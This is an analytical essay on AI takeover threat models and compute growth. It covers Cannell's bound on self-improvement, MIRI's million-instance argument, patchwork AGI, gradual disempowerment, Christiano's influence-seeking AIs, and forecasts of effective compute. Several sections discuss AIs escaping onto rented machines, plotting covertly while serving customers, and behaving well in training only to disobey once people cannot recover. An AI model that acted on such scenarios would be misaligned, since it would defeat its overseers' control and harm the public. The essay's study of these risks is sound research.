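A brain-based estimate can show that some amount of compute is enough, given the right software, but not that a smaller amount would fail, as a commenter on the contest results pointed out, citing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on the computing power of the brain. Cannell therefore needed a separate argument that no far better design exists. He pointed out that evolution found similar solutions in distant species over hundreds of millions of years, and that human engineers then arrived at neural networks too. This makes a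 huge improvement over the brain less likely, but evolution was limited to designs that could grow from cells and survive on food, and engineers have other options.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, AI training needs could fall a long way before they reached the proposed limit. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly a hundred times Cannell's estimate for a human lifetime. Some of the difference reflects breadth, since Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. But *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that brains learn with orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI.

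### Cannell's bound on foom

Cannell used his estimate to calculate how fast an AI could improve itself. He assumed that each round of improvement requires a new training run. The number of runs the world could do in a day is then:

runs per day = number of GPUs × FLOP per GPU per day ÷ FLOP per training run

In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had under a million high-end GPUs, each performing about 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^26 FLOP a day in total. He also assumed that each step above human level takes ten times more training compute than the last. If training human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, the first step above it takes 10^27, which would have occupied all the GPUs in the world for 12 days. If human-level AI takes only 10^24, two steps fit into a week. Cannell said perhaps three steps would fit, but the third would have brought the total to almost 13 days.

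Those inputs can now be updated. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 16 million H100s. According to Li, the raw computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. Another year of such growth would bring the total to the equivalent of about 40 million H100s. The table repeats Cannell's calculation with these figures.

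| Date | Stock in H100s | Human-level training runs per day | Tenfold steps above human level in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (Cannell's inputs) | 1 million | 0.9 to 86 | 0 to 2 |
| End of 2025 | 16 million | 14 to 1,400 | 1 to 3 |
| End of 2026 (projected) | 40 million | 35 to 3,500 | 2 to 4 |

The calculation uses Cannell's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, about half an H100's peak speed with the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses to compare chips. The results are upper limits, because no AI would control every chip on Earth. Cannell thought that only about a tenth of the GPUs were available to rent, and that spreading one training run across the planet could waste 90% to 99% of their computing power.

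Forty times more hardware adds only about two steps, because each step takes ten times as much hardware as the one before. But an AI no longer has to seize the world's chips to get as far as Cannell's bound allowed in 2023. OpenAI alone used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably also had more than a million each. If a developer put its own AI to work on improving AI, that AI would have all the compute that Cannell thought it would have to rent or steal.

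However, human-level AI may need more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If GPT-6 Astra is still below human level in important ways, then nine times the top of Cannell's range was not enough with today's methods. The largest training runs have also grown about as fast as the chip stock since 2023. In 2023, all the world's GPUs would have needed roughly six to eight hours to repeat GPT-4's training, and the projected stock for the end of 2026 would need about six and a half hours to repeat Astra's. If training the first human-level AI takes as much compute as the largest runs of its time, Cannell's bound is about as tight as when he proposed it.

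The bound applies only to improvements that need a full training run. Mishka, a commenter on Cannell's post, argued that AI researchers working for a company would mostly adjust and combine existing models, which is much faster. Another commenter expected this to make AI about a hundred times better over 6 to 12 months, with hardware eventually limiting the gains. Cannell replied that, with the methods of 2023, models could gain lasting new knowledge only through large training runs. If developers find a way for models to keep learning while they work without using much compute, his bound will matter much less.

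### Whether compute needs stay the same

In May 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that the need for compute limits how fast a takeoff can go. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replied that this is true only if the amount needed stays constant.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on Soares's condition. Suppose human-level AI takes as much training compute as GPT-6 Astra, and its developer has the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Running all of them at 10^15 FLOP per second each, the developer would need about two months for one tenfold step above human level and almost two years for two steps. If someone found a method that needs a hundredth of the compute, both steps together would take a week.

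Soares is right that a limit based on today's algorithms can't rule out a foom. But researchers have to find the better method first, and with language models that search takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If researchers can identify good ideas about large models only through large experiments, a chip shortage slows the discoveries that would make chips matter less. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's position for the kind of AI that exists today. It is a weak argument against Byrnes, who expects the decisive discovery to come from researchers playing with toy models.

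### From one AI to a million

MIRI argues that even if an AI needed a whole civilisation behind it, it could get one very quickly. For most things computers do, the hard part is getting a machine to do them at all, and doing them at enormous scale follows soon after. When a company releases a new model, it immediately starts as many instances as its customers want. MIRI therefore expects that soon after AIs become capable enough to take over with a million instances, a million instances will be running.

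This is a good answer for an AI that needs about as much compute to run as current models. OpenAI uses half of its compute to serve customers, and that half was equivalent to some 870,000 H100s at the end of 2025. That would be enough to run a million instances if each needed no more than about 0.87 of an H100, and the estimates for Kimi K2.6 in the previous section suggest that a current model can meet that condition even on long tasks. The chips wouldn't have to be idle beforehand, because a new model usually takes over the work of an old one.

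The answer is weaker if the first dangerous AI needs a lot of compute to run. If each instance needed a hundred H100s, the same chips could run fewer than 9,000 instances. If capacity for running agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it has recently, reaching a million would take about three years. During that time, people would know that a few thousand very capable AIs existed, though they might not know their goals.

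MIRI's answer also assumes that the instances can use the compute for their own purposes. In 2026, demand for AI work was growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, and the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30%. A million instances busy serving customers have little capacity left for a plot. They could do some of the work in secret, but customers would complain within minutes if the service stopped. An AI that escaped onto rented machines would have to outbid companies that already want more chips than they can get. MIRI acknowledges that the instances running today don't all work together.

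It also argues that an AI could do without its own civilisation because it could use ours. The AI would use our robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer depended on people.

Byrnes thinks how far an AI could get without people depends on how much hardware it needs. In his 2023 post, he imagined a world without people where one AI has a server, a solar panel and one robot. The robot builds a second from old car parts, and the two build more. This could work if a gaming computer can control a robot. If each robot needs a data center with 10,000 high-end GPUs, the AI can't expand, and an AI with the goal of surviving has a strong reason to keep people alive.

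An AI could cause a catastrophe even if it couldn't survive it. Byrnes thought that one or a few AIs with von Neumann's ability could probably design a new disease and arrange for its release, so the minimum size for this kind of catastrophe could be a single instance. Larger AIs elsewhere would not help much unless their owners used them to prevent it. He pointed out that governments, which are far more powerful than any laboratory, have failed to stop researchers from making viruses more dangerous.

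Karnofsky's scenario is at the other end of the scale, with hundreds of millions of copies or more. His assumed training run of 10^30 FLOP would take two years on all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. Running the copies may be easier. A million copies at his figure of 10^14 FLOP per second each would need about 100,000 H100s, a size that a single data center, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, had reached by September 2024. But the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in early 2023 was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, even five years after the first one appeared. At that rate, a million copies would need almost 19 times the computing power of all the AI chips operating in late 2025.

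### What would count against each position

Byrnes thinks language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different kind of AI. His forecast of a sudden arrival would also be wrong if a brain-like method appeared and then spent many years as a useful but limited product. It would count against Greenblatt's view if a small team reached superhuman performance on a few chips before any large developer had got useful work out of the same method.

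Yudkowsky's claim about old home computers is hard to test, since he allowed up to a thousand years. It would look much less likely if algorithms stopped improving while AI still needed far more compute than a brain. Cannell listed several signs that would make him take foom more seriously, including human-level AI at the low end of his compute range, a breakthrough in training across scattered machines, and a much larger rental market for GPUs. A sudden thousandfold gain from software alone would directly contradict him.

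MIRI's answer about copying would fail if the first AIs capable of a takeover stayed so expensive for years that only a few thousand could run. Karnofsky does not claim that a catastrophe requires a large population of AIs, so one caused by a handful would make his argument less important without refuting it. It would weaken his argument more if huge numbers of human-level AIs ran for years, with real opportunities to act together against people, and never did.

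The table lists the positions in order of size. Cannell's row uses the cluster counts worked out above for 12-day training runs.

| Position | Minimum dangerous size | Who could reach it | Expected warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Eventually, a home computer from 1995 | Almost anyone who has the algorithm | Days to months, possibly two years |
| Byrnes | One gaming GPU, or more likely ten H100s | Tens of thousands of groups | 0 to 2 years |
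| Greenblatt | A very large cluster at first, much less later | The biggest developers first | More than a year before a gaming GPU is enough |
| Cannell | More than one human-level AI, which takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP to train | Owners of 160 to 16,000 possible clusters | Years of fairly smooth progress |
| MIRI, if an AI did need a civilisation | About a million instances | Three or four developers at the end of 2025 | Very little after the first capable instance |
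| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of human-level copies | Nobody yet; the biggest developers by about 2036 | No figure given, but people would catch some AIs lying or stealing first |

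## Theories in which civilisation as a whole becomes the danger

Estimates of the minimum dangerous size mostly count the chips or copies that one kind of AI would need. They are hard to apply if the dangerous ability belongs to a network of different AIs, or to the companies and governments that use them. Nobody would have designed the whole network, so nobody would have tested it, and no single owner could switch it off.

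### Patchwork AGI

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the main danger would come from large collections of AI services rather than from a single agent. One service might model the world, another plan, and another make the decisions. According to the summary in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), each service would have limited resources and a short-term goal. Together they could be very capable, and some could develop and train new services.

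*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extends this idea. It describes a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a group of agents that can together do every task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all.

One example is a financial report produced by four AI agents. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings. A third, which specialises in reading documents, takes the revenue and profit figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to look for trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have written alone. A patchwork AGI could combine agents' skills in this way for almost any task, by finding suitable agents or buying their help.

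The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which gives developers a reason to build specialised agents. These agents need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects them to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the skills of the individual agents.

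The change could be slow, because companies usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, as they did with electricity. It could also be abrupt if a better *orchestrator*, a program that divides up tasks and chooses an agent for each part, made thousands of existing agents far more useful. Ability would then jump without a new model or any AI rewriting itself.

Safety tests would probably miss this. Developers test a model before they release it, and each agent in the example would fail a test that asked for a complete financial report. Some harmful behaviour also appears only in groups, so a test of a single agent would not reveal it. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude, keeping prices high without communicating, just by watching the market.

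Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network of agents. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do, and look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. But the messages would pass between many companies, and the overseers would need permission to see them all. The network might also include people. If agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

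The evidence that specialists achieve more together comes mostly from human organisations, and AI groups may work differently. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in today's AI groups are often one general model with different instructions, and that these groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. Single models have also improved since Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Human-level AI therefore looks less likely to arrive first as patchwork AGI than it did in 2025. The same process could still make a group of human-level agents much more capable than any of its members.

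### Companies without people

Genewein and colleagues describe this later stage, in which human-level agents could form *group agents*, such as fully automated companies, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members. The idea comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A vote by three directors shows how a group's decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose each director supports launching a product only if it is both safe and profitable. Director A thinks it is safe but unprofitable, B thinks it is profitable but unsafe, and C thinks it is both. If the board votes on each question separately, it decides by two to one that the product is safe, and by two to one that it is profitable, so the company launches a product that only C wanted to launch. An inspector who asked each director about the launch would have expected the company to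 cancel it.

Automated companies might be easier to run than human ones. A human manager can listen to only a few people, so large firms need layers of managers. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee, and the employees could all be copies of one model. Agents could also coordinate through prices and auctions, as separate firms do. Genewein and colleagues leave open which arrangement will suit which kind of work.

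Specialisation could help a company of AI agents keep growing. It saves resources, which the company can use to add more agents, and a larger company can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human history, arguing that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. They are unsure whether the effect will be large for AI.

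Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable AI, because people can record the messages and payments that pass between agents. They propose closed markets in which every agent has a registered legal owner and activity stops automatically when it rises too fast. But agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, and every connection to it is also a way for harm to get out. People could check important outputs, but not at the volume agents could produce. Safety checks also take time and money, so agents that run them could lose business to agents that don't.

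### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of competition could end human influence even if every AI did what its owner asked. The paper says institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For over a century, pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because her own work gives her money to spend.

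History supports this part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they depended on them for taxes and military service. But law, custom and belief also restrain governments, and nobody can say how much of the restraint comes from governments needing their people, because no society has ever been able to do without its people's work.

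The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to other work, but AI might do the new work too. This is a forecast, and history is some evidence against it, since labour's share of income stayed at about 60% through electrification, mass production and computers. The change may also come in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can weaken their users' judgement, forecasts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. In the first stage, employers would still need workers, though perhaps fewer.

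Competition rewards the organisations that replace people with AI fastest. A company whose managers approve every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but not for software. Once students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will have to rely on AI sooner. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals.

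Companies ordinarily replace expensive labour with cheaper machines. Their owners are less certain to give up authority as well, because they have good reason to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AIs may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise them.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AIs could remove this limit by writing, sharing and reading ideas without people. Behaviour can already spread from one AI to others. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality known as "Sydney". News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could make other companies' models imitate it. People did much of the spreading in this case,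 and it caused little harm.

Losses of human influence in one area can also cause losses in another. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising to win rules that let it replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. The industry's history is good evidence that economic power can spread in this way, but many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which shows that recovery is also possible.

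### A state that does not need wages

To illustrate how the steps fit together, suppose a country has an income of 100 units, 60 from wages and 40 from profits and rents, and the government taxes all of it at 30%. AI then triples the country's income and reduces wages to 5% of the total.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Take-home pay | 42 | 10.5 |
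| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

The government could spend 31.5 to replace all the lost take-home pay and still have 58.5 left, almost twice its original revenue, so nobody has to become poorer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for situations like this, in which people may live well but have less and less say over what the economy does.

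Suppose a later government wants to spend the money on data centers to keep up with a rival country. Before AI, a general strike would have cut off most of its revenue, including much of the tax on profits, because businesses could not run without workers. Now a strike threatens only about 5% of revenue. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government does not have to worry that officers will refuse to act against protesters. Most households live on its payments, so it has more leverage than they do. If AI companies have bid up the price of land and energy, cutting the payments could leave people unable to afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*.

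According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments can direct money to those who lose their jobs. In the example, a party that promised to restore the payments should win easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. A government that needs few workers, taxpayers or soldiers would also lose less by ignoring an election result.

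Countries that live on oil money provide the closest evidence. Their governments need less from citizens and can use the income to keep the army and the elite loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a change in where the money comes from. Every oil state still needs people to run its offices and its army, though, so none can show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

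Norway's example suggests that governments should act before the revenue changes. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on each token an AI produces and calls for legislation before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Such a tax could pay for support, but it would also make the state depend on AI for its revenue, and that kind of dependence weakened the citizens in the example. Giving people shares in AI companies would make them less dependent on the state. However, Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite their strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

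### Breakdown instead of drift

Institutions might also fail outright. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes sudden "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which AI-driven manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually undermine governments and markets.

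In Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment, institutions keep running, possibly better than before, but stop serving people. Gradual disempowerment could therefore coincide with record growth and low crime, whereas falling trust and frequent breakdowns would be warning signs of an accumulative catastrophe.

Small failures can spread. Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk* how trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which took more than a trillion dollars off the stock market in 36 minutes. But Kasirzadeh's argument also requires that people cannot repair the failures, and the flash crash isn't evidence of that, because prices regained most of the loss the same day.

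*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes both a slow decline and a sudden breakdown. The decline comes from training AI on goals that people can easily measure. Training an AI to persuade voters is easier than training it to help them decide what they really want, because a developer can count votes. An AI-run police force might reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. At first people would notice such problems and correct the measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to do so. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

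The breakdown comes from AIs that seek influence. Such an AI would do well in training, because good behaviour is a way to gain influence, and it might then do useful work for years. During a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, a few systems would fail, their failures would put others in unfamiliar conditions, and soon many would stop obeying. Each would have more to gain from disobeying once people could no longer recover, so the AIs would not need the shared secret plan that Karnofsky's takeover by numbers requires. Christiano also warned that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that warns them of the danger.

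One reader objected that the essay could leave people thinking robot armies would play no part. AIs with bad goals that controlled a country's weapons could take power by force, and people could not fight back.

The slow decline in Christiano's scenario extends a familiar problem, since people already manipulate targets and statistics. The influence-seeking AIs are more speculative, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce them. He also assumed that developers would fail to build AIs that try to do what their users want. If developers succeed, most of his scenario would not happen, but the competition that drives gradual disempowerment would remain.

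### Power in many hands

Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the power AI gives to whoever holds it matters more than whether AI escapes human control. He assumes that superintelligence exists and speeds up science. The same knowledge of nature that leads to new medicines can lead to new weapons. If some cheap technology could kill most of humanity, superintelligence would help people find it sooner and build it with less skill.

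A well-behaved AI would refuse to help, but armies, open-source developers and others would build AIs that don't refuse. Nielsen thinks research on making AI obedient may increase the danger, because obedient AI is a better product and attracts more investment.

If he is right, a balance of power offers less protection than it seems to. When many rivals own powerful AI, none of them can easily overpower the rest, but more of them can cause a disaster.

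The argument depends on a fact about nature that nobody knows, and Nielsen accepts that people have not yet found such a technology. He also considers the reply that governments, with AI's help, will deal with problems as they arise, much as they agreed to protect the ozone layer. He thinks this works for most inventions but doubts that governments can keep up with superintelligence. Without a sudden takeoff they would have more time, which makes his answer somewhat weaker. Steady research can still produce a sudden discovery. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior US military officers and a former physics teacher, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

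### Whether people would react

Jedlička objects that theories of gradual decline leave out human resistance. In both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts, he argues, every feedback loop makes matters worse while the public stays mostly passive. Yet new technology has often provoked organised revolt. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks AI may divide societies into people who live off it and people who lose out because of it, and that conflict between them could redirect or reverse the change.

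Jedlička gives examples of both failed and successful resistance. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and the power looms stayed. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios still needed their scripts, but AI might remove that kind of leverage. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers still need people. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

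He also doubts that people would lose influence equally everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries giving up the benefits of AI will fall behind, so that the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. But a country that falls behind can still govern itself. The loss would be global only if the leading countries dominated the others, and Kulveit and colleagues give little evidence that they would.

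Trustworthy AI advisers could make resistance easier by warning people about policies that would weaken them and helping large groups agree on demands. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep pace with other AIs. But advice alone would not give people bargaining power. In the tax example, the citizens' strike would still fail even if they had excellent advisers. Advisers would help more if they could also arrange agreements that rivals could check, so that no company or country had to stop alone.

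In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that in many fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons.

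Electricity and computers spread slowly, which is a good reason to doubt any theory in which AI makes institutions fail within months. It is a weaker reason to doubt gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Slow change gives people more time to react, though each step may also seem too small to fight over.

Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform, and they consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence. Some reforms would involve a trade-off. For example, approving new drugs faster could save many lives, but if the time is saved by removing the officials who approve them, people also lose a chance to refuse.

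### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on their claim that it would be permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they will never have a realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI is not enough. Shareholders, for example, depend on managers but can replace them.

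Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to last because strikes, revolts and disobedient officials would no longer work as checks on power, leaving people no way to recover. This prediction rests on theory. People have often regained their rights after a dictatorship, but those dictators needed workers and soldiers, so their history can't be used to predict what would happen under a government that needed neither.

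Railways are a milder case of a choice that is hard to undo. Jedlička notes that Britain set a standard track width by law in 1846, while the United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War. The Americans later converted most of their railways to the British width. They could undo an expensive choice because they still controlled the railways, and people would have lost that kind of control after gradual disempowerment.

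Kulveit and colleagues say that when human influence becomes critically weak is an open research question. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content created by people. People could use these figures to detect a decline in human influence, but not to tell whether they could still reverse it. A government could test that more directly by temporarily taking a task back from AI, for example by having human officials decide all benefit claims for a month.

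## How fast AI compute is accumulating and what it buys

A takeover by large numbers of AIs and the gradual replacement of people both require AI work to become cheap and plentiful. The usual measure of how quickly this is happening is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If its recent growth continued, the supply of AI work would become enormous within a decade, even if no AI improved itself. It is harder to say how much more capable the AI would be.

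### Ten times a year

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiply three growth rates, each of which has been fairly steady for at least a decade. Every year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms get the same result with a third of the operations:

growth in effective compute = 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

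The paper rounds this down to a factor of 10 per year, which compounds to 10^10 in a decade. For every AI instance that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive now.

Spending may not keep growing like that, so they also calculate the effect of flat spending. Hardware and algorithms alone would multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year. They lower this to 4, and 4^10 is about a million. A task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A company that can afford a thousand copies of a model today could afford a billion copies in ten years for the same money.

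If the first two rates are right, the total computing power of the stock of AI chips should grow by a factor of 3.75 a year (1.5 × 2.5). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3.3, and Li's figure for a single recent year was 2.6. DeepMind's hardware estimate is therefore a little high, though rounding 11.25 down to 10 roughly offsets this.

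Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure. Most estimates cover only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these made training 44 times more efficient, a factor of about 1.9 per year, well short of DeepMind's figure of 3. But their largest training run used only 10^19 FLOP, and many improvements help large models more than small ones. Researchers who count every stage of development, not just pretraining, have estimated gains as high as a factor of 10 per year.

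The table shows how much effective compute would grow in a decade under the different estimates that Cunningham and Genewein cite.

| Algorithmic gain per year | What the estimate covers | Chip stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Pretraining of small models | 9 million | 3,300 |
| 2.5 | Pretraining of the largest models | 1.5 billion | 550,000 |
| 3 | Pretraining (close to DeepMind's choice) | 9 billion | 3.4 million |
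| 6 | Scores on many benchmarks | 9 trillion | 3.5 billion |
| 10 | All stages of development | 1.5 quadrillion | 580 billion |

Any forecast for ten years ahead is therefore uncertain by a factor of millions, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from software.

### Money and power

The hardware half of the trend can't last a decade, because it would hit a limit that Cunningham and colleagues call running out of GDP. If companies spent only $100 billion on AI hardware this year (they spend more) and multiplied that amount by 2.5 every year, annual spending would exceed today's world output within eight years.

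Electricity sets a similar limit. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would need roughly 11 gigawatts before cooling. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency stayed constant, AI chips would use all of it in less than five years. If chips did 40% more work per watt each year, it would take nearly seven. Local opposition may slow construction well before then. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led American developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

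For the next few years, though, AI developers may have the money they need. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But investors still provide most of the money AI developers spend, and they could change their minds.

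Developers may reach the amount of compute in Karnofsky's argument within a few years. Karnofsky assumes a training run of 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. The largest runs have grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and at that rate a run would reach 10^30 FLOP in 2031, five years before Karnofsky's date. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could get the equivalent with better algorithms in about three years. So the limits on money and power rule out the later part of DeepMind's decade but not the amount of compute Karnofsky assumes. Nobody knows whether a training run of that size would produce human-level AI.

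### What more compute buys

An operator with more compute can run more instances, run each one faster, let each one reason for longer, or train a larger model. More instances help with work that can be divided, as on Bostrom's MegaEarth, and faster instances help when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. Neither makes the AI better at a step it can't do at all.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord compared pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and longer reasoning to giving the employee more time to draft, criticise and rewrite a report. A developer pays for training once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord estimated that replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining with longer reasoning makes every use about ten times more expensive.

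Ord thought the returns were poor in both cases. In pretraining, halving a model's remaining error takes a million times more compute. In one test, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a single puzzle that his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes.

By Ord's and DeepMind's figures, developers would have to increase effective compute tenfold a year for six years, a millionfold in total, to halve the error just once. With flat spending, halving the error would take ten years of exponential growth in effective compute.

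But halving the error may be worth a great deal. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, using the slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with the first version of its programming agent. On this measure too, as Ord said, compute has to grow exponentially for the score to grow linearly. The index doesn't show what the next 15 points would let an AI do, but they could take it from helping an engineer to replacing one.

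The other reply to Ord is that efficiency gains lower costs. His example was an AI that does human-level work for $10,000 an hour when people had hoped for $1. At DeepMind's cautious rate, its cost would fall to $1 an hour in under seven years, and prices have recently fallen faster than that. Ord agreed that costs would come down, but he expected how fast they fell, rather than the date when training finished, to determine how quickly human-level AI spread through society.

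Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, found this reassuring, because researchers could study a few expensive copies of a superhuman AI for years before anyone could run enough of them for a rebellion. This is a good objection to the idea that AIs could suddenly take over by outnumbering us, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which happens as AI becomes cheap. It also assumes that the owner of the first copies won't use them to make AI cheaper.

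Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that AI has improved mainly through higher spending on each answer. A commenter suggests testing this by comparing how fast that spending doubles with how fast the length of tasks AI can do doubles. If spending doubles faster, each hour of work the AI can do costs more and more, and the trend can't last.

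Ord's argument is a good reason not to expect an explosion from compute alone. It doesn't show that steady growth is safe, because even poor returns add up when effective compute grows by a factor of millions.

### When automated research speeds up or fades

Those figures are based on the assumption that people improve algorithms at a steady rate. If AI did the research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Progress could then accelerate explosively, as in Yudkowsky's argument, or slow down, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

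Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of this process depend on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the number of times efficiency has doubled for each doubling of research inputs, meaning researchers and the compute for their experiments. Davidson and Daniel Eth asked in a 2025 report whether AI-driven efficiency gains could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, so the research input doubles whenever efficiency does. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

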